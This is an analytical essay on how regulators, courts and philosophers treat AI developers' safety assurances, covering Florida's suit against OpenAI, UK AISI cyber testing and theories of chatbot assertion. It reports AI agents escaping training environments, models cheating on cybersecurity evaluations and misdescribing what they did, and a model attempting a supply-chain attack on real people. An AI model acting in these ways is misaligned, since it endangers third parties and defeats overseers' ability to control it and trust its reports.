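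The Commission might be able to get the information it wants without winning this argument. If a company's agents escaped because its staff ignored alerts, that is relevant to whether the company can secure the models it sells. The Commission could treat the July attack as evidence about those models without calling the attack a breach of the Act. A company might still refuse to answer questions about experimental models, and the Commission would then have to show that its questions concerned duties the Act imposes.

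### A British test that supported OpenAI's rating

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. It cannot fine developers or compel them to cooperate. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network without human help, in every run they completed.

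OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version of the framework, this level is roughly for models that can find serious new flaws in many well-protected systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results supported the rating.

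The test suited the claim. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, so the test could also distinguish strong models from weaker ones. It would have supported the rating much less if every model could break in.

The conditions also favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in setting up the test gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company's security team might have stopped or slowed them. But the median attempt with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, so an attacker who failed could afford to try many times.

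The institute confirmed a warning, which is much easier than confirming a reassurance. One successful break-in shows that a model can break in, but even a hundred failures would not rule it out, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. If OpenAI had rated the models as harmless, the institute could have quickly refuted the rating using the same network, but could never have fully confirmed it.

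Someone who accepts the "Critical" rating on the institute's authority still needs separate evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, because the institute tested the models with their safeguards off. When OpenAI first judged that a model called Astra might have reached the critical level, its framework did not specify safeguards for such a model, and Not For Private Gain criticised the company for improvising them. OpenAI said in August that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

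### Why the regulators changed course

A simple calculation can separate the influences on these decisions. Let *p* be the chance that an assurance is false, *h* the harm that would follow if it were, *d* the chance that an investigation would expose the falsehood in time to prevent the harm, and *c* the cost of investigating. Demanding proof is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose a false safety assurance would lead to $50 million in harm, and a $2 million investigation would have a 30% chance of preventing it. If the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the assurance is false, investigating would prevent an average of $750,000 in harm, less than the investigation costs, so it is sensible to take the company's word. If an accident raises its estimate to 40%, the average rises to $6 million and the regulator should investigate, even though its powers and staff haven't changed.

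New evidence seems to have prompted California's decision. Bonta already had considerable powers in 2025, and he told The San Francisco Standard that every consumer protection and criminal law applied to AI. But he lacked a strong reason to think that OpenAI's testing was unsafe. The attack gave him one, and OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control gave him another.

In Europe the effects of the attack are hard to separate from those of the new powers, because OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, twelve days before the AI Office could enforce the rules. The office's requests about training data had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so it would probably have started using its powers that summer anyway. Its question about environments that models cannot escape more likely came from the attack. Legal power affects the sum mainly by reducing *c*, because an office that can fine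 a company for an incomplete answer needs less time and persuasion to get a complete one.

An incident does not have this effect on every government. The White House responded to the summer's break-ins by organising a non-binding agreement among the major AI companies to develop AI responsibly, according to NPR. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the whole industry, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. Officials may also weigh risks that the calculation leaves out, such as driving away an industry that brings jobs and tax revenue.

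The British institute had expertise and a developer willing to let it test models with their safeguards off, so it needed neither an accident nor legal power. Expertise raises *d*. If a skilled team has a 60% chance of preventing the harm, a $2 million investigation pays for itself once the chance of a false assurance passes about 7%, compared with about 13% for the less skilled team. But the institute's access depends on developers' consent, and a developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse. Bonta could compel OpenAI to answer but had no comparable laboratory.

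Regulators who stop accepting a developer's reassurances usually still depend on what it admits. The figure of 80 in Bonta's lawsuit came from OpenAI, and he had good reason to believe it, because a company is unlikely to exaggerate such a number to the official investigating it. Now that he has used it against the company, lawyers for other AI developers may advise them to count such incidents less carefully or define them more narrowly. A fine for incomplete answers discourages careless counting more than narrow definitions, because a company can answer completely and truthfully under its own definition of losing control. A regulator that wants comparable figures from several developers would have to supply the definition itself.

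## How courts treat developers' statements about safety

Judges, like regulators, often have to work out what a developer's statement meant before they can decide whether it was true. American courts have rarely done this with AI safety assurances, and apparently none has yet decided after a trial whether a developer deceived the public by calling a chatbot safe. Most rulings so far have been on motions to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that it should win even if every fact the other side alleges is true. A claim that survives such a motion can go ahead, but the plaintiff has not yet proved it.

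### What a court asks about a statement

Suppose a company sells ladders. "This ladder holds 150 kg" is a statement of fact, which anyone can test by loading the ladder. "We believe this is our safest ladder" is an opinion, and "next year's ladder will hold 200 kg" is a forecast. "A ladder you can count on" is puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A judge who calls a sentence puffery has decided that a sensible buyer would hear it as sales talk, so the company never gave an assurance that could be false.

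Courts give opinions and forecasts only partial protection. A speaker who states an opinion they don't hold misleads people about their own view. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" may assume that the company asked a lawyer. By the same reasoning, someone who reads "we believe the risk is low" may assume that the company ran serious tests and that the results didn't contradict this belief.

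The court also asks how the audience would have understood the statement. Florida's consumer protection act covers any representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", a test quoted in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. The state does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. The audience matters because Florida's courts give weight to the views of the Federal Trade Commission, which judges advertising aimed at children by how an ordinary child would understand it.

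The type of claim determines whether someone must have relied on the statement. Fraud requires reliance. In Delaware the reliance must be justifiable, but Florida's supreme court held in 2010 that it need not be. Appeal courts have not required proof that each consumer relied on the statement in claims under Florida's consumer act.

Finally, a person seeking damages must show that the defendant's wrong caused the harm, while a state seeking penalties or an order to stop a practice usually doesn't have to. A bereaved family may therefore have a harder case over a false assurance than a state that has suffered no loss. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its act, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

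### Three sentences from Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Prosecutors had reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In the complaint, Uthmeier quotes many of OpenAI's statements. The table lists three of them, from vague to specific.

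| OpenAI's words | Likely kind of statement | What would show it was false | Florida's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Puffery, or a statement of purpose | Proof that OpenAI didn't mean it | A company can value safety and still be bad at it |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Partly fact, partly sales talk | Proof that the default settings don't protect teenagers | "Helps" claims only some protection |
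| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on certain data science tasks | Fact | Repeating the test | The statement may be true |

Florida argues that the mission statement was insincere, citing the computing power that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment team and allegedly withheld. It also quotes Jan Leike, who led the team, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If Florida is right, OpenAI committed what Austin called an abuse. But a judge could easily decide that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its maker's mission, or that nobody can measure how much safety is enough to make it "core".

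The sentence about teenagers is easier to challenge, because a court can check whether the protections apply "by default". The phrase implies that they work without a teenager or parent having to do anything. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT did not verify ages, and that parents received alerts only in limited situations, and only if the family had chosen to link their accounts. If the protections depend on OpenAI knowing that the user is a teenager, they may do nothing for a 14-year-old who gives a false date of birth. OpenAI could reply that the protections can help keep teenagers safe even if some are still harmed.

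Florida also uses this sentence in its fraud claim, for which it has to prove reliance. The complaint cites a post on the LinkedIn page of OpenAI, and LinkedIn is a network for professionals. A few parents may have let their children use ChatGPT because of the post, but the state would have to find them, or find parents who relied on something similar. It would also have to show that the post came before any death it is said to have caused, and many of the deaths in the complaint happened in 2025. The claim under the consumer act does not have these problems.

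The statement about data science is specific, which makes it the easiest to test and easier to sue over if it is false. But Florida offers no competing result on those tasks. It cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, which is a different kind of work. The statement is also about the product's capability rather than its safety.

Florida needs its other claims for bystanders such as the people shot at Florida State, who were not harmed by believing anything OpenAI said. Those claims do not depend on anyone believing an assurance, and they include negligence, defective design and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety).

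### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court had already let a claim under Florida's consumer act proceed against a chatbot company. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play invented characters on the company's app, Character.AI.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of her other claims proceed, including those for deceptive practices and negligence. The deceptive practices claim concerned chatbots that presented themselves as real people, and in some cases as therapists. Conway declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected. She treated the app as a product where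 Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations.

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app had deceived Setzer. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the settlement meant that no appeals court would adopt Conway's reasoning in this case.

The ruling in Garcia's case helps Florida more with its claim about ChatGPT's humanlike manner than with its claim about OpenAI's advertising. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language misrepresents it as having human characteristics. Garcia's case had little to do with what a company may say about its test results or its commitment to safety.

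### What investors could and could not sue over

Investors have tested more of companies' statements about AI in court than users have. They filed 7 AI-related securities suits in 2023 and 15 in 2024, according to *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026). All three are lawyers at Cooley, writing partly to tell companies how to avoid such suits.

Investors accused GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, of exaggerating what its AI could do. In August 2025, a federal court in California dismissed the complaint, partly because GitLab had so often written "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". The judge took these phrases as corporate optimism, not verifiable fact. The investors had also quoted three former employees who described problems but could not name a feature that had underperformed.

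General Motors did less well with more exact language. Its self-driving car unit, Cruise, had called its cars "fully driverless" and said they had reached "Level 4 autonomy", a grade defined by an engineering society. In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan dismissed the claim about "fully driverless". It did not reject the claim about "Level 4" on the question of falsity, because it could not yet tell whether the cars met the technical criteria. Pao and colleagues point out that the two phrases meant nearly the same thing.

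In December 2025, a federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's statements about its driving technology, including how safe it was. The court read Elon Musk's statements as saying that people could drive more safely with the technology's help, not that it drove more safely than people. Tesla had also warned investors that the technology was highly complex, which made it harder to infer fraud from the company's missed deadlines.

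These rulings would apply only partly to safety assurances made to the public. Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that the company lied or was reckless, and Tesla's warnings helped it on that point. Florida's consumer act doesn't require this, though to win penalties the state must show that OpenAI should have known better. The words "we believe" may also protect a company less in an advertisement. The Federal Trade Commission holds that a company making an objective claim about a product, however modestly phrased, implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim.

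The close reading in the Tesla case is more likely to carry over. A court that distinguished driving safely from helping people drive safely would probably also notice the word "helps" in OpenAI's post about teenagers.

The General Motors ruling suggests that a lawsuit over a statement such as "the model did not cross our threshold for biological weapons" would be harder to get dismissed than one over "our model is safe". However, engineers outside General Motors had defined Level 4, while AI developers mostly define their own thresholds and can argue that applying them is a matter of opinion. Even so, the ruling gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, and Pao and colleagues expect companies to gradually adopt it. People who want assurances that outsiders can check want specific wording instead. California's SB 53 counters the move towards vagueness slightly by requiring large developers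 to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

Developers that advertise specific safety figures can face legal action over them. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose how it defined and calculated such measures if it advertised them. No judge ruled on the claim. Supporting such a precise figure takes extensive testing. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

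### A product that did not exist

The clearest recent ruling against an AI company's promoters came from Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. Kevin Kulak lent $250,000 to Movado, a start-up that said its phone app used AI to watch people exercise and to treat their muscle and joint problems. In April 2026, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled without a trial in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* that the two founders had obtained his money by fraud.

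The founders had told Kulak in a presentation that the app "is visually monitoring the user" and provided "autonomous care via mobile-phone". The sister later admitted that they had no working product at the time and that the autonomous platform was only a "vision". The founders argued that Kulak's complaint was about forward-looking statements. McCormick rejected this because the founders had used the present tense and had never said the technology was unfinished.

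In *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), Bloomberg Law took the decision as a sign that Delaware courts won't always treat inflated claims about AI as puffery. The court's reasoning on fraud has that effect when a company says a product works and it doesn't, though the reasoning doesn't mention puffery. In March, a Delaware magistrate had taken a similar approach in a case unrelated to AI, refusing to dismiss fraud claims over a company's oral statements, according to Weinstein, Richter and Epstein in *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery*.

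The brother said he was "not a technical person". McCormick held that this was no excuse, because a reasonable person in his position would at least have found out whether the technology worked before asking for money. A court might also reject this excuse from a chief executive who called a model safe without understanding the evidence.

The case was unusually easy, though. One founder had admitted the facts, the other had refused to discuss them, and by the end neither had a lawyer. A single demonstration can also show that an app doesn't work, but a claim that a model is "safe" is harder to disprove, because every model causes some harm and "safe" doesn't specify how much is acceptable. The Delaware reasoning would apply most directly to a false statement about what a company has done, such as "we tested this model for three months before release" when it had tested the model for only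 a week.

### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting its safety testing as adequate. It alleges that the company brought forward the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of testing into one week. "Adequate" is a judgement, so the claim will probably depend on what OpenAI had told people about its testing and what its staff thought at the time.

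On September 28, 2026, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would last while the case continued. According to WLRN, he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The injunction would also bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, from claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes it lacks, and from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. It would also restrict the collection of data from children under 13.

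In a video quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier described one of these demands as "no more calling this product safe, accurate, or reliable". That goes further than an order against misrepresentation, which would let OpenAI say that ChatGPT was safe for a particular use if it could show this was true.

On the Friday before Florida Attorney General Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI reported that training of its most capable models "remain[ed] paused" after an agent got out of its training environment and reached a public chatbot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. After the filing, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the pause and said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place".

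This was another assurance, and Florida was in effect asking the judge not to rely on it. Florida wants an outsider to make the decision that OpenAI would otherwise make for itself, once it was confident. American courts are generally wary of dropping a case because the defendant has stopped voluntarily, since it could start again. But the pause makes the danger look less urgent, which matters when a judge is considering an emergency order.

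An injunction might not reach OpenAI's research. Tom's Hardware notes that the part of the consumer act Florida cites makes such orders "effective throughout the state", and doubts that an order would have force outside Florida. The demand about minors in Florida fits the court's powers much better than the demand about developing models.

No ruling on the injunction request has been reported. In September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. The lawsuit continues, and FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* said the state judge would decide on the injunction.

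### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They accuse the company of promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Several complaints focus on children under 13. Nebraska's attorney general said the chatbot was not appropriate for them, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

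The states want civil penalties, damages, and orders changing how ChatGPT deals with young users. They also want OpenAI to hand over profits it made from young users who were harmed, and some want it to delete data it allegedly took from minors unlawfully. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a much broader demand that OpenAI stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. No accepted test for that exists, so a court that granted the demand would have to find one or appoint somebody who could.

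Courts hearing separate suits may disagree about the same statement. One court might decide that "safe" was puffery, while a court in another state might let a jury consider it. Nebraska has also sued under a law on designing online services for children, so it might win on that claim even if its deception claim failed. A company facing nine such suits might settle, as Character Technologies did, which would leave the law nearly as uncertain as before.

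OpenAI publicly replied to the eight states that "no system is perfect" and that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections (Mint). This is a sensible defence against a claim that the company was careless, but a weaker one against a claim that it told parents less than it knew about the imperfections.

OpenAI has set out its legal arguments more fully in private suits by families and survivors of the Florida State shooting. In October, it told a federal court that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In Garcia's case, Conway had rejected a similar argument about products, at least for claims about design. On or shortly before November 25, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss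 amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A dismissal would do little to answer a state's claim that OpenAI's own advertising was misleading, or California's suit over the company's claims of strict control during testing.

### Leaders' warnings as evidence

Uthmeier based much of the injunction request on warnings by OpenAI's leaders. Altman had told the UN Security Council days earlier that the company "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had described "a meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. Uthmeier told the court that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction, Engadget reported.

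A company can support a rule that binds all its competitors and still oppose an order that binds only itself. OpenAI says it wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry—not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

On November 12, 2026, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The case is at an early stage.

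In a deception case like Florida's, a private warning can show that a company did not believe its public reassurance. The nonprofits can instead use the warnings as evidence that the business itself is unfair, because its leaders think it could kill a great many people. That argument doesn't require anyone to have accepted an assurance. The nonprofits still have to show that they are entitled to sue. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, though the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it spent resources responding to the practice.

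The rules of evidence make warnings more useful in court than reassurances. A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's past statements against it, but a defendant that wants to prove its product was safe normally has to produce witnesses or records the other side can challenge, not just quote its own press release. A judge will also ask what a warning was about. Altman's fears about losing control of future models are relevant to an order about training them, but have very little bearing on whether ChatGPT gives teenagers bad medical advice.

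Tesla's warnings to investors made fraud harder to prove. Similarly, an AI company that tells investors its models might cause a catastrophe has a better defence if those investors later accuse it of hiding the danger. But the same warning could help a victim of the catastrophe show that the company foresaw the danger and should have done more to prevent it.

### Voluntary standards in negligence cases

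A negligence claim depends on whether the developer failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the developer made a false statement. The court has to decide what care was reasonable, and standards and frameworks are obvious places to look.

Following a common standard helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee that it will win. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. The court held the tugs' owners responsible even though few owners supplied radios at the time, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. An AI developer that tested its model as thoroughly as its competitors did would have some evidence of reasonable care, but a jury could find that the whole industry had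 tested too little.

The standard also has to address the danger that caused the harm. A developer could use a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, to show that it had a process for reviewing risks. The certificate would be weak evidence that the developer acted reasonably in letting a particular model discuss suicide with a 14-year-old, especially if its own staff had raised the problem and the reviewers had ignored them.

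Legislators can give a standard more weight than courts would. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows a risk-management framework from NIST, a federal standards agency. The defence covers only violations of that law, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. Ohio's proposed presumption for verified systems would go further by applying to injury claims.

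A developer's own safety framework is more likely to be used against it. American courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its internal rules, but most don't treat the breach as negligence in itself. If they did, a company that promised three checks and performed two might be worse off than one that promised and performed none. An internal rule helps a plaintiff mainly because it shows that the company knew about the danger and thought it could afford the precaution.

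Florida uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in this way. The state alleges that the framework required extensive evaluation by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors for high-risk systems, and that staff were dismayed to see it treated as an afterthought when the company launched GPT-4o. OpenAI rated that model's risk as medium, so it may reply that the strictest requirements never applied. The framework dealt with catastrophic risks, and a hurried test for biological weapons, for example, would not explain why ChatGPT encouraged somebody's delusions.

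A company's voluntary promise sometimes becomes the legal standard for its conduct. A statute or contract can make it one, as SB 53 does for large developers' frameworks. Negligence law can too, when someone takes on a protective task and another person relies on them to do it. For example, a hotel may have no duty to provide a lifeguard. But if it advertises one, a parent may stop watching the pool, and the hotel could then be liable if the lifeguard wanders off.

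Florida may be relying on this idea when it alleges that OpenAI assumed its duties "voluntarily", although the complaint ties those duties to selling ChatGPT in the state and doesn't name a particular promise. Parental alerts would fit the lifeguard example well. A mother who turns on self-harm alerts may read fewer of her son's conversations, which leaves her worse off than before if the alerts don't work. A framework for catastrophic risk fits poorly because hardly any parents have read one, let alone acted on it.

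When a company improves a safeguard after an accident, courts generally don't let a plaintiff use the improvement as proof that the company had been negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. This protection doesn't apply when a company weakens its framework before an accident. If a developer deletes a required test from its framework before releasing a model, it hasn't violated the new version, but a jury may still see the old one and ask why the test was no longer necessary.

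## Where the human model of uptake fails for machines

Florida's case against OpenAI concerns what the company said, how its audience understood it, and who should answer for it. This fits the usual model of an assurance, which has a speaker with intentions, a hearer who recognises them, and someone to blame if the assurance is false. With AI, any of these may be missing. The speaker may be a chatbot that tells a parent it is safe. A developer may vouch for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The hearer may be another model that a bank uses to read the developer's documents.

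### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

A mother asks a chatbot whether it is safe for her 14-year-old son to use, and it says yes. The same answer from a shop assistant would be an assertion, and she could complain if it turned out to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot has asserted anything.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that they serve to describe the world correctly, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next word in a text fails the first requirement, because its outputs serve only to be likely text. Further training for correct answers may fix that, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model would still fail the second.

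Butlin and Viebahn argue that hearers can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, the speaker responds to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself, but pressing the button doesn't punish it, because it has no interests to damage. They say the same of today's chatbots. If they are right, the developer has something to lose when a chatbot makes a false statement about its own safety, but the chatbot does not.

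Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, weigh the case on both sides. People keep using chatbots partly because they are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to use words for different purposes. People complain when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact but not when it writes a false sentence in a story they asked for, which suggests that only some of its outputs present things as facts. A chatbot can also defend a statement, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows it is wrong.

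Assertion seems to require understanding the words, having beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the hearer thinks, and being subject to certain norms. Williams and Bayne reply that these all come in degrees. A toddler who answers a question about her day with "zoo!" seems to be reporting a visit, although she may not fully meet any of the requirements. They call this proto-assertion and put chatbots in the same category. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment in which researchers found internal activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting that activity made the models treat false statements as true, so it was working at least somewhat like a belief.

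This middle position is attractive, but it doesn't tell the mother how much weight to give the reply. Adults make allowances for toddlers and wouldn't ask one whether a swimming pool was safe. A chatbot makes its proto-assertions in fluent, confident prose, so little reminds a hearer to make the same allowance.

### Two arguments that it cannot

Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that nobody can learn causes from statistics alone. Old church records from Murcia, Spain, show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if people had prayed for it within the past month. Prayer might have caused the rain, but more probably droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The correlation fits both explanations, so a system that learns only correlations cannot tell them apart.

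Tiehen then argues that understanding minds requires understanding causes, for example that fear makes people run away. On an influential account, someone who asserts that it is raining intends to cause the hearer to believe it, partly by getting the hearer to recognize that intention. A system that doesn't understand causes can't understand beliefs, and so can't intend to produce one. On this argument, the chatbot that called itself safe produced text but did not assert anything.

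Language models do well on tests of understanding minds. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of nested mental states, compared with 82% for people. Tiehen attributes this to models learning how words such as "believe" and "want" go together, rather than how beliefs and wants affect behaviour.

The weakest step is probably the claim about learning. Pearl's limit applies to systems that only observe, but developers now also train models by having them write code, run it and see what happens, which is a form of intervention. This training might teach a model about causes in software without teaching it anything about minds, but it makes a blanket denial that models can learn about causes harder to defend. Tiehen also concedes that the argument may fail on other accounts of speech, such as those on which an assertion merely expresses the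 speaker's belief.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from ethics. A cooperative speaker takes the other person's conversational goal into account and acts on it, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint project owes it in return. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an apology or an explanation, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is replying owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot was not showing respect, and so was not asserting anything in the way people do when they give their word.

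The example is persuasive, but the argument's conclusion about the machine rests on what people think they owe it, and people have often been wrong about whom they owed respect. Chatbots could also still be informative if the argument is right. Almotahari suggests that they may pass on knowledge as animal signals do, or as reliable clocks do. A clock can be useful without intentions as long as it is accurate.

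### Who answers for the chatbot's words

One way to fill the gap is to treat the chatbot as speaking for its developer. When a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, the shopkeeper is really dealing with the father. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology.

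Löhr thinks the idea fails for a more advanced assistant that keeps learning from its owner. Such an assistant might promise to buy a product when it comes out, then fail to do so. Amazon could reply that the device works as advertised and is still learning, which would leave the customer with no one to hold responsible for the broken promise. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap and says it leaves a dilemma. Either such machines do not really speak, in which case people have no words for what happens in these conversations, or society must broaden its idea of responsibility to include some chatbots. Löhr prefers the second option.

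The dilemma is less pressing for statements about safety. A developer cannot foresee everything its chatbot will say, but it can easily foresee that parents will ask whether the chatbot is safe. It can test the answers and train the model to give better ones. Whether or not it chooses to do so, it can hardly claim to be surprised by the answer. Williams and Bayne object that in ordinary chatbot conversations nobody has endorsed the output in advance, but a law could treat the developer as having endorsed whatever its chatbot says about its own safety.

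A Canadian tribunal did something similar in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay compensation. Holding chatbots responsible as well could weaken a company's responsibility by giving it something else to blame. The chatbot has no money to pay damages, and retraining it would not compensate the passenger.

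Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, argues that a person who repeats an expert's claim can pass a challenge back to the expert, but someone who repeats a chatbot's claim is left "holding the buck" if nobody steps in. He considers a warning such as "ChatGPT can make errors" inadequate, and would rather tell people to trust a chatbot as much as a conversation in a dream. He also notes that a false claim does less harm if a test soon follows. If a chatbot says its code works, the user can run it within a minute, but the mother may not learn for months whether the chatbot was safe for her son.

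### Whether the hearer can complete the act

Some philosophers give the hearer a larger role in determining what act an utterance performs. Eid argues in *The Power of the Interlocutor* that the speaker starts the act and the hearer's uptake completes it. Eid builds on Quill Kukla, who holds that hearers can settle what a speaker has done even against the speaker's intention. Lucy McDonald, by contrast, holds that hearers can only block an act by refusing uptake. If Kukla is right, the mother might turn the chatbot's reply into an assurance by taking it as one, though none of this work is about AI.

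Most accounts define uptake as recognising what the speaker intended, so if the chatbot intended nothing, the mother has nothing to recognise. Cousens points out this difficulty in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* and would drop both intention and uptake. In their place, Cousens would say that an utterance gets its force from what it adds to the conversational score, the running record of what has been said and settled. Once the chatbot has called itself safe, the mother can check its later replies against that statement, whatever was happening inside the machine.

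Cousens has a practical reason for holding that a machine-written promise can count as a promise. A school that receives an email from a software company promising to delete pupils' data can no longer tell whether a person wrote it. If only human authors can promise, the school does not know whether it has a promise. On Cousens's account it has one either way, as most schools would assume.

Even so, a hearer's uptake does not make the statement more likely to be true or give the hearer anyone to collect damages from. If a mother's trust were enough to create an assurance, the most trusting parents would have the most assurances without being any safer. Hearer-based accounts work best when a company stands behind the message, as with the email.

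### How well models describe their own conduct

A thermometer is useful without asserting anything, as long as its reading changes with the temperature. Likewise, a chatbot's answer about its own safety is useful only if an unsafe chatbot would answer differently. But a developer can train a dangerous model to call itself safe as easily as it can train a harmless model to do so.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give little reason to rely on models' accounts of their own behaviour. AISI ran five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five cheated by breaking the rules or going outside the limits of the task, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When questioned afterwards, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI warns that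 there may have been more cheating that its monitoring missed.

AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, so Austin's term "abuse", meaning an insincere act, may not apply. But the person who asked is still misinformed. A user who wants to know whether an agent stayed within its permissions is better off checking the computer's logs than asking the agent.

Models can also give the right answer and then act against it. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will go on to use) against real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently attacked even where it had said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other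 companies' models gave similar results.

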